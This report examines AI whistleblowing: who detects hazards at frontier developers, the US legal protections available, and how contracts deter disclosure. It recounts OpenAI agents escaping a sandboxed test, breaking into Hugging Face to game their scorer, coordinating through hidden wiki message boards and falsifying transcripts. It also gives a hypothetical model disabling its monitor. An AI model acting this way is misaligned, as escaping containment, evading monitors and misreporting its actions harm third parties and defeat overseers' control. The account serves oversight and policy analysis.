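# AI whistleblowers and informants: how insiders detect hazards first, and how governments protect them and use their help

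## Who reports AI hazards and why governments depend on them

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. In artificial intelligence, the best-placed whistleblowers are people who work at or alongside frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models. California law counts a developer as frontier if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These insiders run the tests, read the logs and see draft safety reports before anyone in government does.

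Insiders' position became a public issue in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that until governments oversee these companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements let staff complain only to the company itself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employees Want Protections to Speak Out on ‘Serious Risks’ of AI* (2024). They added that AI companies have a great deal of unpublished information about their systems and "only weak obligations" to share any of it with governments, as quoted in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Policymakers in Washington also worried that they could not write effective AI policy without whistleblowers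 to explain the technology's dangers, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

An informant gives information to the authorities confidentially and often repeatedly, sometimes in return for money or leniency. A cooperating witness may share in the guilt and helps investigators in exchange for lighter treatment. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or any other punishment for making a report. A protected disclosure is a report that is illegal to punish because it meets a law's conditions on who reports, what they report and to whom. A true report made to the wrong person may not qualify.

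### Five people with something to report

Employees who report a hazard inside their company usually have the most recent evidence and the best chance of getting the problem fixed quickly. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 well-known cases from outside AI, dating from 1978 to 2020, and found that half of the whistleblowers first told someone within the organisation. At least 83% eventually told an outsider, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample comes from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it leaves out anyone whose manager listened and fixed the problem. The retaliation figure is therefore probably a poor guide to how often ordinary internal complaints lead to retaliation.

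The staff at AI companies most likely to spot a hazard are safety researchers and red-teamers (people who deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses), who raise concerns as a routine part of their job. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warns that an employer can therefore argue that such a person was "merely doing their job" and not whistleblowing. AIWI wants statutes to cover this on-duty speech explicitly.

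An employee who reports to an authority may know just as much as one who reports internally, but is sharing company information with an outsider, and the employer may sue as well as dismiss them. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes, according to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025). An employee who stays in the job and keeps giving an agency information in confidence is an informant. This continuing supply of information is more useful to the agency than a single letter, but it lasts only while the arrangement stays secret.

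Others resign and speak publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company for life. OpenAI gave way after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Resigning attracts more attention than an internal memo, but the person then loses access to new inside information. The law also protects public speech less than reports to officials. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, covers reports to government bodies and to people with authority inside the company, but not to newspapers.

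Outside evaluators are organisations or researchers, not employed by the developer, that test its models or review its incidents. They can find what insiders have overlooked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them. When OpenAI let METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigate a serious incident in 2026, it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or its own investigation had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A company can also decline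 to invite an evaluator back, and California's AI safety law doesn't protect evaluators against that.

A cooperating witness is someone who took part in the wrongdoing, such as the manager who ordered a result deleted or the engineer who deleted it. This person can explain who decided what and why, which investigators can seldom learn from a log, but faces prosecution as well as dismissal. Beri and Baker judged that 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers in their sample were complicit to some degree, so it is often hard to separate witnesses from wrongdoers. Investigators have to allow for a guilty witness's incentive to blame somebody else.

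### Why officials learn late

A frontier AI model can be dangerous before its release, because it can act on real computers while the company is still training it, while testers are probing it, or while staff use it for their own research. Most product regulation assumes that the danger begins with the sale, so it fits frontier AI poorly. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay setting out METR's case, argues that the usual remedy, a test just before release, cannot catch a model that misbehaved months earlier in training or internal use.

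Internal versions may also be riskier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that companies often run models internally without the refusals and filters that customers meet, and may let them change code or launch training runs. Users complain about publicly sold models, journalists write about them and rivals analyze them, but none of this happens with a model that only employees can reach. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and with pharmaceuticals, where companies must file trial protocols and results before and during testing. AI regulators have nothing similar. They need information to know what to ask for, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

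So the evidence is in company logs, and officials mostly learn what the company decides to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly observed that, except when employees speak up, most of what outsiders know about developers' practices in general comes from what developers deliberately disclose, either by choice or because a rule requires it.

SB 53, California's AI safety law of 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. But the developer is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition, and the definition is narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A state emergency official told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI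 itself later asked California to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

*Trust but Verify (2026)*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives two reasons why SB 53 leaves so much to the companies. AI changes too fast for detailed rules written in advance, and the developers hold much of the expertise. The law therefore lets developers design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. But the checking is weak. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in SB 53 for independent verification, and Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what a company must disclose about its internal models.

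California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, suggests how large the shortfall can be. The state alleges that OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had admitted to investigators that there were more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and not every loss of control is a successful attack. The higher number came out only because an attorney general was already investigating. Most hazards first appear when no investigation is under way, and an employee's report can start one.

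However, insiders do not always detect hazards first. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs over the preceding weeks. In both accounts, the traces were in OpenAI's own systems and nobody acted on them in time. A government that relies on whistleblowers will hear only about hazards that an employee has noticed and understood.

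### Four legal tools

People who discuss help for whistleblowers often run together four different kinds of law.

Under laws against retaliation, a worker whose company punishes them for a protected disclosure can sue the company or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or their old job back. These laws do not prevent the company from firing the worker, who may wait a long time for a remedy. The United States has no general law of this kind for private-sector employees. It has a patchwork of state laws and federal laws for particular industries such as railways and food, which LawAI, a legal research institute, sets out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

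A company may claim that a whistleblower disclosed a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because the company takes care to keep it secret. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers only the disclosure.

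Only the state can grant immunity from prosecution, which covers a witness's own part in the wrongdoing. Use immunity bars prosecutors from using a witness's compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that witness. Transactional immunity is broader and bars any prosecution for the offence the testimony concerns. A non-prosecution agreement is a contract in which prosecutors agree not to charge someone who meets set conditions, usually cooperation. Like both kinds of immunity, it does not stop an employer from firing the person.

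The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, rewards useful tips with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Beri and Baker favour a similar scheme for AI, partly because an AI researcher who speaks up may be giving up a very lucrative career. Awards are rare. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people.

A hypothetical example shows how the tools serve different purposes. Nora, an engineer, tests models for a large developer in San Francisco. In one test, a new model switches off the program monitoring it. The company publishes a risk report that describes the other tests but omits this one. Nora tells her manager, then the state Attorney General, and the company fires her.

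- **Retaliation.** She can sue, because SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report did so.
- **Lawsuits.** If she gave the Attorney General's office the test log in confidence, the 2016 Act should defeat a trade-secret claim. If she posted the log online, it would not.
- **Prosecution.** This matters only if she broke the law herself, for instance by helping to conceal the result. She would then want an agreement with prosecutors before handing over anything that incriminated her.
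- **Reward.** The SEC pays for tips about breaches of securities law, so the omission would have to have misled investors too, and a penalty would have to follow.

Nora's situation is plausible. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider could notice that a whole document was missing, but only an insider like Nora could notice one missing result.

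### Dangerous but legal

Suppose instead that the company publishes Nora's result in full and releases the model anyway. Its report is now accurate, and perhaps nobody has broken any law. If she warns the Attorney General that the model is unsafe, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect her, because it covers reports of legal violations. The central difficulty is that most whistleblower law protects people who report illegality, while many AI hazards are legal because legislatures have written few rules about what a model may be able to do. In a starker example from LawAI, testers find that a model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway.

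SB 53 narrows the gap by protecting "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that nobody can confidently calculate such figures for a new technology, and that employees who are unsure whether a risk meets the threshold may keep quiet. Nora probably counts as a covered employee, but a colleague in another department who saw the same log might not.

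The main alternative is the standard of "substantial and specific danger", under which a person may report a serious hazard even if it breaks no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used it for decades, but only for government employees. Illinois applies a version of it to private workers, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend it to people working on AI. Using the Hugging Face attack as an example, Sayidali and colleagues write that if an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

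The case for caution is that courts can check for a breach of law against a fixed standard, whereas danger is a forecast, and competent engineers disagree about forecasts. LawAI also worries that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its staff, and might make instructions for misuse public. This is a stronger objection to protecting publication than to protecting a confidential report to an official. As for vagueness, Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts applying the federal standard have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Their reply is persuasive but limited, because those courts were not judging predictions about how an untested AI model would behave.

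Changing retaliation law alone would not close the gap, because the other tools also depend on an actual or suspected violation of law. The 2016 trade-secret shield covers reports of a suspected violation, and an SEC reward is a share of the penalty for a violation. Under a broader retaliation statute, Nora could warn the state about a danger that breaks no law and keep her job, but the company could still sue her over the log she attached.

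## How insiders and outside researchers have noticed AI hazards first

Two incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents in 2026 are documented well enough to show who noticed what, and when. In July, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. In May and June, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, but the public did not hear about it until September. In both cases, OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble, but outsiders told the public first.

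### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The table gives the order of detection according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

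| Date | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, and some were reaching the internet against the rules | The agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in ExploitGym were scanning the internal network and using a message board | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
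| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone had gained administrator control of the server, which had just crashed | Rebuilt the server; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken in, but not whose | Told law enforcement, then the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI | What Hugging Face had announced | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
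| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert pointed to odd behaviour in ExploitGym | Began shutting the test down |
| 20 July | Both companies | Their evidence matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI | | Told the public |

The entry for 27 June is the most troubling, because on-call staff had connected the network scanning with the message board two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems. Yet when the server crashed in July, the leaders of incident response did not know that the board existed or see why it mattered. An employee who disagreed with the advice of 27 June had those two weeks to object.

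OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour fitted neither of its usual categories, safety incidents and security incidents, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Those signals probably look clearer in hindsight than they did to someone on call, who was watching a test meant to make models attack things. OpenAI now plans a formal route for passing on what employees notice, and rules on who may halt a test.

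Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, but the company could not tell which model was behind it until its records were compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server.

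### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original disclosure to announce that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, but the investigators could say at the top whether it had removed anything important. The investigators took no payment. They interviewed nine researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible for the attack.

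The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra time changed what they could establish. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

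Wijk and colleagues concluded that many agents had received impossible tasks, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the program that scored them. The Decoder had previously reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Under the revised account, securing the answers would not have removed the incentive to attack.

The review had a serious weakness. The three people doing it had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

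In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. The complaint is nearly right about the dates, since almost all the data came from the last seven days of a longer official window, but it leaves out the two extra visits. A bigger limitation was that the terms excluded any inquiry into whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

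### The German wiki

Nine days after the evaluators published their findings, people with no access to OpenAI's systems showed a wider pattern. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and three colleagues had searched the public internet for traces of AI agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted internet access might still be able to edit, then checked the candidates with a script (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

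In late August they found DseWiki, a German site for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and now held roughly 17,000 posts by agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had been sharing answers to timed research tasks.

One of the wiki's moderators was the first person known to have noticed the posts, and began removing them as spam on 2 June, with no reason to suspect anything worse. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June. SiliconANGLE reports visits to the site from OpenAI's network on 21 June. The timing suggests that someone at the company had found the wiki by then, more than ten weeks before the public learned of it.

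Von Arx and her colleagues had to infer from circumstantial evidence whose agents these were. The posts came faster than people can type, and about half the usernames hinted at OpenAI. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterwards. Each clue has an innocent explanation; for example, a prankster can choose any username, and many companies rent Microsoft's computers. Together the clues made a strong case that the agents were OpenAI's, but they could not show what OpenAI's management knew.

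Insiders supplied the missing information. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Reuters, 4 September). Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false and said the wiki would not have belonged in the report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated.

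A day later the company confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). People still dispute whether it deliberately hid the episode. Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. SiliconANGLE reports a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had treated misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as a matter for research, not disclosure. The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

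Politicians reacted within days. Fortune (2026) reported that one Democrat promised hearings if the party won the House of Representatives in November. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering questions from the European Union.

Other volunteers repeated the search and began finding more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, 12 more websites had been found, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's own review went much further, and by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reported that four were Australian government bodies.

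At the start of October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, and Hugging Face remained the worst case it had found, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A notice does not necessarily mean a break-in, since some agents had only used their internet access in ways OpenAI had not intended. The number of organisations notified is also not comparable with the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit, which counts events. Still, the gap between a dozen websites and more than 100 organisations gives some idea of how much outsiders miss when the company holds the logs.

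### A forecast from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). First at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

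His statement revealed no confidential document, test result or incident. The long version printed in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* mentions one specific event, the Hugging Face attack, which was already public. The closest he came to inside information was his claim that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but admit their fears in private. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The rest is his judgement of two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not grasped the scale of the danger, and that Anthropic understands it but races anyway because it expects nobody else to behave responsibly.

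Coxon gave an earlier date in a Wall Street Journal interview, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He said things could be out of control by the end of 2027 on the present course. He called Anthropic's safety work sincere, but argued that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

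Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone over the next decade at more than 10%, but added that Anthropic was doing its best. He supported Coxon strongly on the lack of a plan but less so on the timing, because a risk of more than 10% over ten years is a different forecast from a loss of control by the end of 2027.

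Insider.gr also describes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that leading figures in AI signed in July. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. The statement said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. This is milder than Coxon's view that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but it supports his claim that worry is common at the top of the industry, although the signatories expressed theirs openly.

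Others regard such predictions as alarmist. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were preposterous. Some sceptics suspect that the predictions are marketing, meant to make a product sound valuable by calling it dangerously powerful. Coxon is unlikely to have had this motive. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that equity is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that the forecast is correct.

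Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within two days, and he later testified in New York. But the letter that Blumenthal's office published the day after Coxon resigned dealt with specific matters on which a senator could demand answers: the posts on the wiki and the limits on the METR and Redwood review.

### When the insider is probably wrong

Most experts rejected the alarm raised by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, even though he had inside access, was sincere and was willing to accept the consequences. His job included testing LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, for discriminatory language. In 2022 he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings. Managers looked into the claim and dismissed it. Lemoine then went to the Washington Post and published a transcript in which the chatbot described a fear of being switched off. Google suspended him and later fired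 him, saying that he had broken its data-security rules.

Critics objected to what Lemoine inferred from LaMDA's words, though hardly anyone disputed that it had produced them. A program trained on human conversation will produce talk about feelings whether or not it has any, and his questions had invited such talk. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine replied that she had treated it like a machine and so received a machine's answers. That reasoning would have let him dismiss any reply that contradicted his claim.

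### How to test a warning

Suppose Nora, the hypothetical engineer, gives the California Attorney General her log of a model switching off its monitor. An investigator's obvious first step is to demand the company's copy and compare the two. If they match, the log is genuine, though people may still interpret it differently, as they did Lemoine's transcript. If the company's copy has disappeared, the investigator can ask what happened to it.

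Logs are usually better evidence than memory because computers record events as they happen, but an AI agent may be able to alter the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of their transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the examples they spotted were small experiments. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. An investigator could run the same check on whatever the company handed over in Nora's case.

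Next, someone outside Nora's team could repeat the test. If the model disables its monitor in, say, three runs out of 50, her report stands even if her own run was unusual. If it never does so again, the result is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be rare or the company may have retrained the model. Replication also requires access to the same model. OpenAI restricted access to the one that led the Hugging Face attack, for good safety reasons, so the evaluators could not query it. The wiki researchers published their data, so others could check and extend their work.

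Several witnesses are stronger evidence than one only if they learned of the event separately. Five engineers who heard about the test from Nora add almost nothing to her account, even though two who each watched it would be separate sources. The wiki story was convincing partly because researchers had reconstructed it from public traces, while people close to OpenAI described what officials there knew. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is weaker support, because the two worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments.

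None of these checks can settle a forecast before its date arrives. An investigator following up Coxon's warning would do better to start with his claim about what executives admit in private, because internal messages and colleagues' testimony could confirm or refute it now.

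## How AI companies discourage disclosure

Much of the pressure on AI employees to stay quiet comes from agreements they signed when they joined or left the company. Employers seldom need to enforce these agreements, because an employee who isn't sure what an agreement allows, and who could lose a job, savings or a visa by guessing wrong, will often say nothing.

### Contracts, money and visas

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids an employee from revealing company information. AI companies have good reasons to want one. A thief could copy and run a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Details of security systems help attackers, and chat logs contain users' personal data. In a post introducing its current whistleblowing policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that its technology has implications for US national security. The company therefore forbids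 current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

These reasons do not apply to non-disparagement agreements, since criticism need not reveal any secret. A former employee who writes that her old company rushes its safety tests reveals nothing useful to a thief, but she still breaks her agreement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that people who are unsure of their rights may keep quiet because of an unlawful clause that no court would enforce.

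Employees who hold equity, meaning shares or similar claims on a company's value, have more to lose by disclosing. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Employees come to own their equity in stages, called vesting, and can sell it only at certain times, so someone may have several years' salary tied up in the company. Fired employees usually lose whatever has not vested. Courts have not settled whether compensation for retaliation must cover that loss.

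An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a public court, so colleagues and regulators may never hear of them. Meta used arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir about the company. An emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily and must keep to it, according to the institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). An AI researcher who had signed the same terms could face the same order.

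Many AI researchers in the United States hold H-1B or other visas that depend on their employer. An H-1B holder who loses their job generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Winning back pay two years later would do little for a researcher who had already had to move her family abroad.

Blacklisting is harder to document, because a company that decides not to hire somebody doesn't have to explain why. The fear is reasonable, since only a few companies train frontier models and a specialist may have nowhere else to do the same work. OpenAI's policy prohibits "any adverse action" against people who raise concerns, but its examples, such as demotion and isolation, all apply to current employees.

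Employees may also not know whom they can talk to. The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January allows staff to go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company. But it lists media leaks as misconduct, along with taking documents out of the company's computer systems "unless protected by law". Suppose Nora, the hypothetical engineer, worked under these rules and wanted to copy her test log for the Attorney General. She would have to work out for herself what the law protects, because asking the company's lawyers would reveal her plan.

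### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose vested equity. Companies routinely cancel unvested equity when people leave, but vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned.

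Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal left him free to talk about the terms, while colleagues who had signed risked their equity if they did.

The day after Vox's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Altman may well have been right that OpenAI had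 never used the power, but the provision could still discourage departing employees from speaking out as long as they believed the company might use it.

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, published on 4 June. Eleven of them had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

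1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff voice concerns about risk, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
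4. They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious, because each employee would decide when the other routes had failed, though the signatories accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. OpenAI has since largely met the first request but only partly met the second, because its anonymous line leads to its own compliance team. It has not accepted the fourth.

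OpenAI's exit agreements had mainly restricted public criticism, but in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about restrictions on talking to the government. They alleged that the company's contracts could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that staff apparently had to seek permission before contacting regulators, though OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop such disclosures. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote that the agreements might be stifling legally protected reports. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October.

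### Rule 21F-17

The whistleblowers' complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids any action to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. Gitau and colleagues explain that the SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone, so it can act against a clause that an employee has merely signed.

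The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. A year later, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that their company's agreements contained a similar term.

However, the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not stop a company from contractually forbidding employees to talk to a state safety official. Only the SEC enforces the rule, so an employee with an unlawful contract depends on the agency to act. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass a similar law protecting disclosures about AI.

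### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that the company's human resources department then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

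OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He called this normal practice there. He also said the company told him that the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

OpenAI said that the security concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

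Aschenbrenner admits sending the document, so the dispute is about why OpenAI fired him. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar drafts. If they kept their jobs, his explanation is much more likely. His case is also awkward for a company that defends confidentiality on security grounds, because his memo argued for guarding its secrets more closely. In January 2026, OpenAI and another dismissed employee also disagreed about the reason for the dismissal, in a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

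### Internal reporting systems

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has not published its broader policy on breaches of law and other misconduct. Google DeepMind has published no policy of its own and relies on Google's Code of Conduct and a helpline run by Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

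The table draws on these documents, the companies' answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and the account of Anthropic's system in AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
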